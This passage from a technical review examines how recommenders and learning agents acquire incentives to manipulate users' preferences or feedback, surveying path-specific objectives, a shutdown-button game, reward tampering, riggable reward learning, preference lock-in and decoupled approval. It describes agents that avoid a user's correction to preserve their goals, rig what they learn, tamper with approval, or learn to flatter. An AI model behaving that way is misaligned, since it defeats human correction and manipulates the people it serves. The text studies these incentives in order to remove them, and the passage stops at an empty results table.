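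The methods can give different results, as an example of Pearl's shows. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at what the patient would take without treatment, which is none, the drug does nothing. If we fix it at one tablet, the drug works. Similarly, suppose a recommender has a user whose interest in cycling would have grown this summer whatever the site did. A good baseline forecast includes that growth, so cycling posts score higher than they would under a fixed value that treats the user as still indifferent.

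### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow, and a person is standing on the short one, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
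| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and collects a reward of 10. With a penalty of 11 for barging, the same behaviour would earn −1. A designer could add that penalty here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one, so the researchers use the penalized total only to evaluate the agents afterwards.

The path-specific agent uses the fixed value, so while the person is on the path, it calculates its score as if they will stay there whatever it does. Barging and then taking the short path scores 0, because the person is still in the way in that calculation. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it, and it also earns 1 in real reward and 1 on the penalized total.

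The objective removes the agent's reason to harm the person but gives it no reason to avoid harm, because the score doesn't penalize barging. Under the payoffs in the table, barging and then taking the long path also totals 1, so the agent prefers going straight to the long path only if delay lowers its score.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. The score always starts from the current state, so once the person is in the river, the fixed value is "in the river", the short path scores 10, and the agent takes it. This agent averaged 1.43 in real reward and 0.9 on the penalized total. Each barge carries a penalty of 11, so the gap of 0.53 implies about five accidents in a hundred runs. An agent that never used the short path would have incurred the same penalties without the extra reward and ended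 near 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues think this kind of adaptation is often what we want, since the agent responds to changes in the world without causing them on purpose.

The paper does not discuss the risk of selecting agents by their real reward. The clumsy agent earned 1.43 in real reward, and the careful one earned 1. A developer who trained several agents on the path-specific score and then kept the one with the highest real reward would choose the clumsy one. Repeated often enough, this selection would bring the incentive back, so the developer has to use the path-specific score to choose between agents as well as to train them.

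### When the default is the agent's own behaviour

An earlier version of the idea shows why the default should not depend on the policy in training. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized a suggestion by the researcher Chris Olah. An AI takes an action A, which affects a channel B and an outcome C. The aim is to maximize a utility U(C) while ignoring whatever A does to C by way of B. If B is the program that computes the AI's reward, for example, the AI should have no reason to rewrite it. Let d be the AI's policy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and let d′ be an alternative. The alternative's value is

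v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, B from P(B | do(A)), A′ from d′, and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

When an alternative policy is evaluated, the channel behaves as it would under the AI's own policy, while the outcome responds to the alternative. A policy is optimal if no alternative has a higher value when the channel behaves as it would under the policy being tested for optimality.

Taylor applied this to a game about a shutdown button. The AI earns one point for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and earns points for shutting down if somebody does.

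| Action | Is the button really pressed? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, the button is left unpressed, and making paperclips looks better given an unpressed button. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, and shutting down looks better given a pressed one. The only solution is to do each half the time. The button is then pressed half the time, and shutting down and making paperclips are each worth 5. Pressing the button is worth 2.5 and destroying it 4.5, so the AI leaves it alone, as intended.

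The agent's real utility is 0 in every run, because nobody presses the button when it shuts down and somebody does when it makes paperclips. The calculation treats the button as independent of the action, but the button is completely determined by it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity when they take the default from a separate policy that stays fixed during training. Decoupled approval, which they also count as a case of their method, takes its default from the agent's current policy but samples a different action.

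Commenters on Taylor's post found another problem. In one comment's example, the AI sees the result of a coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it is not. A sensible AI would make paperclips after heads and staples after tails. Under Taylor's rule, the coin is not evidence about the button in the imagined world, so the AI always makes whichever object is worth more. The AI therefore ignores evidence about the button as well as its own influence on it.

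Whether a recommender would make this mistake depends on how the designer sets the delicate state. A baseline forecast starts from everything observed at the current step, so a user's recent searches about vegetarian food can inform it, whereas a fixed value does not reflect signs that the user is about to change.

### A simulated recommender

The second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws 10 users, with loyal types drawn more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. The network gets a reward of 1 for each click. Clicking makes users more loyal, and seeing a type of article makes them slightly more interested in it. A population of networks runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps the training process replaces the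 worst networks with copies of the best.

Each network learns from step to step to predict what its users will click. The copying also rewards longer-term effects, because it favours networks whose users have become easier to predict, whatever the cause. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, assuming that a site should not try to change people's tastes but may earn their loyalty with good service. They tried all three ways of setting the preferences in the score: their starting values, the values they would have reached under random recommendations, and a rule by which each type's favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

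Over 100 runs with different random starting points, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The baseline policy did slightly better than the two heuristics. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, loyalty changed as much, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving each network to a different set of users at every step. This looked better at first only because it slowed learning. It later made the networks more accurate, and they then caused more drift than before.

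Preferences also drifted when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. They drifted faster under an accurate recommender, which shows people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive eliminated only part of the drift. It could not have eliminated more in this simulation, because any recommender that shows people what they like strengthens those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable.

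The experiment suggests that the method adds little overhead and does what the theory predicts in a simulation whose rules the researchers wrote. It can't show how strongly real people's tastes follow their feeds. The researchers also had perfect access to every user's preferences, which no site has. They could not report whether users ended up better off because, they say, designers do not really understand what desirable behaviour towards preferences would be.

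### Why no experiment can measure the effect beyond one step

In a simulation, a programmer can replay the same user with the same random inputs under two different actions, but nobody can do this with a real person. In Pearl's aspirin example, the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated is to treat them, and then they are no longer untreated.

For a single step, averages solve the problem. The score is

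score(a) = Σ_z E[U | a, z] · P(z | ā)

A site can show one group the default feed to learn how common each mood is, and use other groups to learn how people in each mood respond to each feed. If the default cooking feed left 80% of users calm and 20% angry, the political feed would score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 and the cooking feed 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28. The calculation is valid as long as no unmeasured factor affects both a user's mood and their clicks.

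This breaks down over two steps. Suppose today's post affects whether the user comes back tomorrow. Coming back leads directly to clicks, a path the objective allows. It also exposes the user to more posts, which change their preferences and so their later clicks, a path the objective removes. To score today's post, the designer needs to know whether the user would come back after the real post, to work out the clicks, and whether the same user would come back after the default post, to work out their preferences.

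Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because it behaves as if the cause had one value on one route and another value on the other, like a witness who changes their story. They proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if a permitted route leads from the cause to some variable, and both a permitted and a removed route lead on from that variable to the outcome. If there is no such variable, and the random inputs are independent of each other, experiments can determine it. This answered a question that Pearl had left open in 2001. (Farquhar and colleagues cite the theorem with its condition reversed, but they correctly name the robust state after the first step as such a variable.)

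Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, an AIDS drug. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Every variable except the headache affects survival directly. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this, because the researcher wants to include pneumonia's direct effect on survival but exclude its effect through antibiotics. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

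The proof constructs two worlds where every possible experiment gives the same results but the effect differs. In the recommender version, each population below has three equally common types of user, and the table shows which post would bring each type back the next day.

| User type | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Only post B | Either post |
| Second | Only post A | Only post A |
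| Third | Only post A | Neither post |

In both populations two thirds of users return after post A and one third after post B, so an experimenter who shows posts at random can't tell the populations apart. Suppose post A is the default and post B is the action to be scored. The permitted route uses a user's response to B, and the removed route uses their response to A. Suppose also that a user who returns on either route is certain to click later, and any other user clicks half the time. In Population 1 every user returns after one of the posts, so the chance of a later click is 1. In Population 2 the third type returns after neither, so the chance is 5/6. Showing the same person both posts on different days would not settle which population they belong to, because the first post may have changed them.

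To get a single answer, the designer has to add an assumption that no experiment can check. For example, the designer could assume that a user's response to post A gives no information about their response to post B. The calculated chance of a later click is then 8/9 for both populations, which is wrong for both. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the assumptions statisticians use for such effects, including that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. Two decades of work have not solved the problem, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects with a recanting witness as generally impossible to determine without stronger assumptions.

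Linear models are an exception because each route's effect is a product of coefficients that experiments can measure. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) redefines the effect so that it can be determined even when there is a recanting witness. But the redefined effect is a different quantity, so a designer would need a new proof that no incentive remains before training an agent on it.

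Farquhar and colleagues reply that even a poor forecast of the delicate state removes the incentive. As long as the forecast does not depend on the action, the model that the agent is trained on has no path from the action to the delicate state. This is a strength of the method, but an agent trained with a wrong forecast still serves preferences that the user would never have had. A fixed value avoids the measurement problem because it does not require anyone's response to the default, and *MONA* avoids it by giving the agent no reward from later steps.

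### What the designer has to know

The guarantee covers only the variables that the designer lists as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Suppose a news site lists its readers' political opinions as delicate but treats their trust in the site as robust, much as the simulation treated loyalty. The agent then has no incentive to change opinions, but it keeps its full incentive to build trust by any means that works, including flattery. Choosing which variables to protect is partly an ethical decision, and the designer may unknowingly leave out the one that matters most to the user.

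The designer also needs to observe the delicate state, at least in part, and beliefs and moods are hard to observe. A site that infers its users' preferences from their clicks has only an estimate, and the agent's choice of posts affects that estimate too. If the designer uses later clicks to update the estimate while scoring an earlier post, the forecast depends on that post, and the agent can again raise its score by changing users' preferences.

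Tests since 2022 have been small. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane and Ward, 2023) introduced two simple games for evaluating deception and analysed a path-specific method, which removes the paths through which deception benefits the agent. It compared this method with shielding, a family of methods that stop an agent from taking actions classed as unsafe. There seems to be no evidence from widely used language models, where the incentive to please the user matters most.

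Sahbane and Ward also object that such an agent will not deceive the person who gives it feedback, but will not persuade, teach or coordinate with them either. It may still do these things by accident, or when doing so increases its reward through some other path. But the objection is serious for any system whose purpose is to change people. Suppose an AI tutor is rewarded when a student passes a test, so that its reward depends on what the student has learned. Listing the student's knowledge as delicate removes the tutor's reason to teach, but leaving it off the list lets the tutor influence the student's beliefs in whatever way raises the test score. The designer could instead protect only some beliefs, but would then have to say which changes of mind count as learning, which is close to the specification problem that delicate states were meant to avoid.

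## Scoring outcomes by the person's current preferences

To use a path-specific objective with a baseline policy, a designer has to forecast how the user's preferences would have developed. A simpler method, called current-preference evaluation, uses the preferences the user holds now. The system still predicts each action's outcome, but it scores every outcome by those current preferences, so its score doesn't directly improve if the user becomes easier to please.

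*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose reward function is written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can replace the paper with one it has written. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, nothing the agent does can change its goal. The instruction can also refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, and swapping the paper doesn't change that. A designer can likewise score a recommender by the preferences the user ends up with, started with, or would have had without the system.

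### A frozen model of the user

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, diagrams a recommender that is rewarded for real clicks, which depend on the user's changed opinions. A designer can instead freeze the system's model of the user's original opinions and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The diagram then has no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, which rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. In the invented example of the two feeds, the recommender shows cooking if the model was frozen while the user was calm, as it does under a path-specific objective with a fixed value.

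A frozen model makes mistakes, and training steers the recommender towards posts whose clicks the model overestimates. The model also goes out of date, because people change for reasons unrelated to the site, so the designer has to replace it now and then. The recommender may then gain by influencing the next model.

### Agents that foresee a change in their own reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study this problem for an agent whose reward function a user can correct while the agent is running. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. One setting determines whether it gains or loses a point for each rock in the goal area, and another does the same for diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. The user corrects them if the agent passes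 by, and the agent can flip either setting by standing on that setting's tile. An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that can rewrite their own code, proposed that such a program should judge its plans by the reward function it has when it makes them. Let S_t be the situation at step t, Θ_t the settings at that step, and m the last step. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises

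R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

and Schmidhuber's agent maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Future settings no longer affect the score of any situation, but they still affect what the agent will do, because at step k + 1 it will judge its plans by Θ_{k+1}. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push the rocks back out to make room for diamonds.

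If the agent takes this into account when it plans, it predicts that passing the user will give it the corrected settings, and that it will then collect diamonds from that point on. By its present settings that is a bad outcome, so it walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. It has an incentive to do this because its present action affects its later settings, those settings affect its later actions, and it scores the resulting situations by its present settings. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will tend to protect their goals in this way. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

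Suppose the agent plans as if today's reward function would also guide all its later actions. The later settings then do not affect anything it scores, so it has no reason to flip or protect them. It does not avoid the user, receives the correction, and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues took the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) on agents that people can safely interrupt.

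A recommender with a regularly updated user model could have an incentive to keep users' preferences fixed, depending on whether its training accounts for the updates. Suppose a site replaces its model of each user every month, and training scores a whole year of recommendations by the January model. If training accounts for the monthly updates, the recommender gains by keeping the user's interests as they were in January, because new interests would produce a new model in February, and the recommendations that followed would score badly by the January model. If training assumes that the January model will choose the posts all year, the recommender gains nothing by keeping the user's interests the same.

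Protecting the reward function from change can be useful when an accident might corrupt it. But people should be free to change their own preferences, so here the agent that ignores the change is better. A designer may build the wrong kind of agent unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a learning method that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, naturally take such changes into account, while Q-learning naturally ignores them.

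### People act on their preferences

The result for the agent that ignores the change holds under two conditions. The reward must depend on the situation and not on the future settings, and the settings must be private to the agent, with no direct effect on the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues mention that the second condition can fail because an agent may gain by changing its own goals to convince others that it will cooperate. A person's preferences also fail this condition because people act on them, although settings stored in a computer may well be private.

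Carroll and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is what he wanted at the start, so scoring by his initial preferences favours frightening him. Charlie rated his original situation −1, but he rates the new one −5 because he is worried and still falls short of his target.

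The assistant changes Charlie's preferences to get a higher score, even though it scores everything by the preferences he had at the start. Current-preference evaluation holds constant the preferences used to score the outcome, but not the preferences that drive Charlie's behaviour. A path-specific objective that treats his target as delicate and keeps it at two would hold both constant. His predicted drinking would then be one unit whatever the assistant does, so the assistant would gain nothing by frightening him.

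### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

Current-reward-function optimisation uses the agent's reward function at the time, even if that function is wrong. Many agents have to learn what a person wants while they are acting, and such an agent may be able to choose which goal it learns. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who decides on a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking is the easier career and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. How much control the child has over the decision depends on what each parent would answer.

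| What the parents would answer | What the child's choice of parent does | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, but the child does not know what | Reveals a fact that is already settled | Uninfluenceable |
| Each banker or doctor with equal chance, independently | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the child knows it | Decides the career | Riggable |

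A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions do not affect, so that acting can only reveal it. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h, meaning everything the agent has done and seen, must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the ways the world might be. The weaker property, unriggable, means that no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse fails in general, although Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function and the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

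A chess example shows why it is not enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that it will want its own side to lose. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

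With a riggable process, the agent will even accept an outcome that is worse by every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point under either career. The child still asks her, because it would then get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of the problem, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, a parent on either side and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal. When both parents would say doctor, the agent never asked. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it took the money and scored itself 4.9, but its reward under the correct goal was −0.1. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother to get an answer it could already predict, and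 earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer, and scored itself 5.2 on average, compared with 2.45 under the correct goal.

An assistant that learns its user's preferences while it works could fail in the same ways. It might never ask a question whose likely answer would make its task harder, or ask only when it expects the user to state a preference that is easy to satisfy.

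Armstrong and colleagues' remedy turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a fixed policy and defines the goal as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. In the grid, the fixed policy was to walk to the mother. Agents trained this way went straight to the right object when they could predict her answer and asked her when they could not. When the answers were independent, these agents earned a reward of 5.0, about twice the ordinary agent's actual reward.

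Everitt and colleagues also describe a more direct method, in which the agent treats the person's true preferences as a hidden constant and everything the person says or does as evidence about it. Under conditions like those above, such an agent gains by influencing the evidence only if that makes the evidence more informative, so it has little reason to manipulate the person's answers. But the designer has to specify in advance how evidence relates to preferences. The agent cannot learn this from data, because nobody observes the true preferences. The usual assumption, that people choose roughly rationally, does not describe someone the agent has manipulated. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

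Treating preferences as constant works poorly for people whose preferences change. If a user stops enjoying crime novels, the system has to reconcile the old and new answers as evidence about a single unchanging taste. A system whose goal depends on a counterfactual can ignore a user's actual correction because the user would not have made it under the fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. The feature that stops the agent from steering the learning process also makes it harder for the user to steer it.

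### When the reward function itself changes

Carroll and colleagues assume that the person changes. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, replaces the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the situation and θ. The model doesn't specify which θ should be used to score each step, so the designer has to choose.

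In the conspiracy example, the system can also leave Bob alone, and after one such step a converted Bob returns to his original state. As before, the original Bob scores exposure at −100 and the converted Bob scores it at +100. The original Bob scores being left alone at +10, and the converted Bob scores it at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, exposing him at all H steps gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving him alone throughout gives 10H. With two steps, exposure totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. With three, exposure totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, and the gap grows with each additional step.

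One could defend this result by arguing that, if the numbers are right, the converted Bob gains more than the original Bob loses. That requires the two scales to be comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues use a second set of numbers to show why comparability matters. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. In both states the person would rather be left alone. But over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them at every step earns 0 + 20 + 20 = 40. The system influences them against the wishes of both selves, only because the second self scores both options higher.

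Scoring every step by the initial preferences avoids comparisons between selves. The table gives totals for Bob over three steps.

| Preferences used to score | Bob at the start | Expose him every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he holds at each step | Original | 100 | 30 |
| Those he held at the start | Original | −300 | 30 |
| Those he held at the start | Converted | 300 | −300 |

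Initial-preference scoring protects Bob if he is still in his original state when the system first learns his preferences, but works against him if he has already been converted by then.

### Lock-in

A system that scores by the converted Bob's preferences exposes him to conspiracies at every step. If he changes his mind by chance, the system tries to convert him back, because his new preferences don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They suggest that a therapy chatbot could have the same effect if its developers learned a model of one user's preferences and then trained the chatbot to satisfy it over long simulated conversations. If the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

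Lock-in can also make a system obstruct someone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in the video game *Overcooked*, where players put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. The person cares about the score and about delivering soups, and comes to enjoy any task by doing it. If they put a single onion into a pot, their liking for that job rises from 0 to ½, and they may start working in a different part of the kitchen. The robot scores everything by the person's original preferences, so it counts fewer deliveries by the person as a loss and gains by blocking them from picking up an onion at all. As with Charlie, the incentive arises because preferences affect what the person does.

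We cannot tell from the scores and transitions alone whether lock-in is bad. Carroll and colleagues retell the conspiracy example as a story about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana does not want nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energised. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so a rule that scores by initial preferences leaves Diana on her sofa just as it leaves Bob alone. Many people would want the system to treat the two cases differently, but no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can do so.

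### The poet who dislikes poetry

Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10. Derek initially scored a poet's life highly, so the best policy by his initial preferences is to encourage him to write and to keep encouraging him however unhappy he becomes.

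Derek comes to dislike poetry as a side effect of the life the assistant encourages, not because the assistant needs him to. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on his preferences, but there is an impact incentive, because every optimal policy changes them. A path-specific objective that held his ambition fixed would also favour encouragement if motivation alone were enough to get him writing. With more extreme numbers, satisfying the initial preferences can make the later person arbitrarily unhappy.

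In a more familiar example, a user enjoys a site's first clickbait headline and then loses trust in its recommendations. If the designer scores each step by how the user feels at the time and looks far enough ahead, this loss counts against clickbait, and the system mostly shows ordinary news. If the designer scores every step by the user's initial preferences, the system shows clickbait every time, because each headline is scored as if the user still trusted the site.

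### Scoring by the preferences a person would have had

Freezing preferences leaves no room for the changes that people go through anyway. Natural-shift scoring, which corresponds to the envelope of an agent that nobody switched on, allows for these. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have held by then if the system had followed an inaction policy, meaning that it had done nothing:

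Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose Bob has already been converted when the system starts. If left alone, he would return to his original state after one step, so his converted self scores the first step and his original self scores the rest. The best three-step plan is to expose him once and then leave him alone, which earns 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 and releases him from lock-in after one step.

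The release depends on the system keeping to its plan. Exposure keeps Bob converted, so if the system replans at the next step, his converted self scores the first step of the new plan, and the system exposes him again. Carroll and colleagues list the optimal policies for systems that replan at every step, and the policy for natural-shift scoring keeps Bob converted. A path-specific objective with a baseline policy would have the same weakness in this example, because it also starts again from the real situation at each decision.

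Natural-shift scoring does not help Derek either. Without the assistant he would never become a poet and would keep his ambition, so the assistant would go on using that ambition to score the life he now dislikes. Replanning does not help if the assistant looks more than one step ahead. This is probably because the unhappy poet, left alone, would give up writing and then want it again, so the assistant still counts his future self as ambitious.

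A person's natural development may also be bad. If a man's friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory, natural-shift scoring will eventually rate conspiracy videos by the standards of the believer he would have become without the site. It also gives an AI tutor or therapist no credit for helping people acquire better preferences that they would not have acquired without help.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a recommender because it always shows something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranking posts by upvotes would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

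### Does relearning preferences prevent lock-in?

Regularly relearning the person's preferences is an obvious response to lock-in, and it helps when those preferences change for reasons outside the system's control. If Bob stops believing in conspiracies after a talk with his sister, a system with an up-to-date model leaves him alone, while one with a frozen model would try to convert him back. Relearning also helps Derek, because the system stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet. But if his ambition returns after he gives up writing, the system will start encouraging him again, and he may go back and forth like the agent that pushes rocks into the goal area and then out again.

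Relearning a person's preferences does not help when the person remains content with how they were influenced. The converted Bob tells the system that he wants more conspiracy videos, the new model records this, and he sees more of them. Asking him again gets the same answer. Users' ratings of real conversations with Claude also suggest that people mark down only the harms they notice, so relearning would probably correct those harms and reinforce the rest.

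Relearning also makes the system follow the person's latest preferences, which is not always what the person asked for. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A system that relearns her preferences places the order, and one with a frozen model of them refuses. Refusing may be the help she wanted if she is giving in to a craving, but it obstructs her if her doctor has told her that the diet is no longer necessary. More frequent relearning cannot settle which case applies, because that depends on why her preferences changed.

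## Decoupled approval and short-horizon approval

Repeatedly asking people what they want keeps a system up to date, but the system's own actions help shape their answers. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to raise their ratings, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ones. Uesato and colleagues looked for a way to train such a system on feedback it can influence without giving it an incentive to do so.

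### Feedback that an action can corrupt

In their model, the agent carries out an action a in situation s, and the situation becomes s′. The agent also submits a query k, which is an action for the person to judge. The person's true approval of k is δ(s, k). The training program receives a possibly corrupted version, c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), because in the new situation the person may be in a different mood, or something may have interfered with the record of their answer. In ordinary training the query is always the action the agent has just carried out, so if that action distorts the feedback, the training program never receives undistorted feedback on it.

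Unlike a signal such as a click, which records what happened at one step, approval is the person's judgement of an action and its likely consequences. Training can therefore maximise the approval of each action by itself, without crediting it with approval from later steps. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person knows the world well enough for this to produce the best behaviour in the long run.

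The person could avoid the corruption by having the agent describe each action and scoring it before the agent carries it out. But the agent would have to wait for the person at every step, which makes this impractical.

### How decoupled approval works

Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. Each step of training runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the situation s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy π, and independently draws a second action k from the same policy.
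3. It carries out a. The person judges k, at once or later.
4. The training program receives the possibly corrupted approval d̃ of k and updates θ, the numbers that define the policy:

θ_new = θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) makes k more likely, and α sets the size of the move. Higher approval of k gives a stronger push towards k. If a and k were always the same action, this would be the ordinary method. Farquhar and colleagues treat the procedure as a special case of a path-specific objective.

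An invented example shows what the second draw does. A chatbot can send an honest reply, which its user would score 6, or a flattering one, which the user would score 4. Flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to the next score they give.

| Reply the user scores | After an honest reply | After a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 11 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 |

In ordinary training, the judge always scores the reply the chatbot has just sent, so training compares 6 with 9 and favours flattery. Decoupled approval collects all four scores. The honest reply scores two points higher in both columns, so its average stays two points higher however often the chatbot flatters.

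The general proof needs one assumption, which is that the corruption adds the same amount to the approval of every query. The amount may depend on the new situation s′ but not on k, so d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′). The average update is then

E[d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The corruption splits off as a separate product because the agent drew a, which leads to s′, independently of k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so the pushes towards each action, weighted by how often the agent draws it, cancel out. This leaves the update that uncorrupted approval would have produced. Corruption still makes single updates noisier, but on average it does not push the policy in any direction. This works even if the person neither recognises tampering nor marks it down.

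Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning. It needs a correction because the system requests feedback on some actions much more often than others, and so updates their estimates more often. With the correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval. Without it, the system can settle on tampering even though the person gives the same feedback. To predict what a system will learn to do, a designer therefore has to examine the learning method as well as the feedback.

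### When the influence depends on the question

Some limit on corruption has to be assumed, because nobody could learn anything from the answers if an action could replace them all with the same number. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises its own approval and that of no other action, which they call self-aggrandizing.

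Changes in preferences are often of this kind. A user who has come to enjoy conspiracy videos scores those videos higher, rather than scoring everything higher by the same amount. Suppose flattery makes the chatbot's user fonder of flattery, adding 5 to the score of a flattering reply and nothing to the score of an honest one. If the chatbot sends flattering replies with probability p, the honest reply averages 6 and the flattering one 4 + 5p, so flattery scores higher on average once p exceeds 0.4. A chatbot that seldom flatters will learn to flatter even less, while one that flatters half the time will learn to do so always.

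Uesato and colleagues suspect that the guarantee would still hold with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough at each step, but leave the proof to later work. The example suggests why rarity matters. It also suggests that decoupled approval protects least when a model already takes such actions often, and ordinary assistants do seem to favor their users' views.

The person's task is also harder, because they have to judge an action that nobody carried out and imagine what it would have led to. If the action is a reply, reading it to judge it may change them as much as receiving it would.

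### Tests in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passes through objects in that world, so the agent can interfere with it. A program supplied the approval using value estimates from an agent trained on the true rewards, and it did not penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed threshold.

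| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
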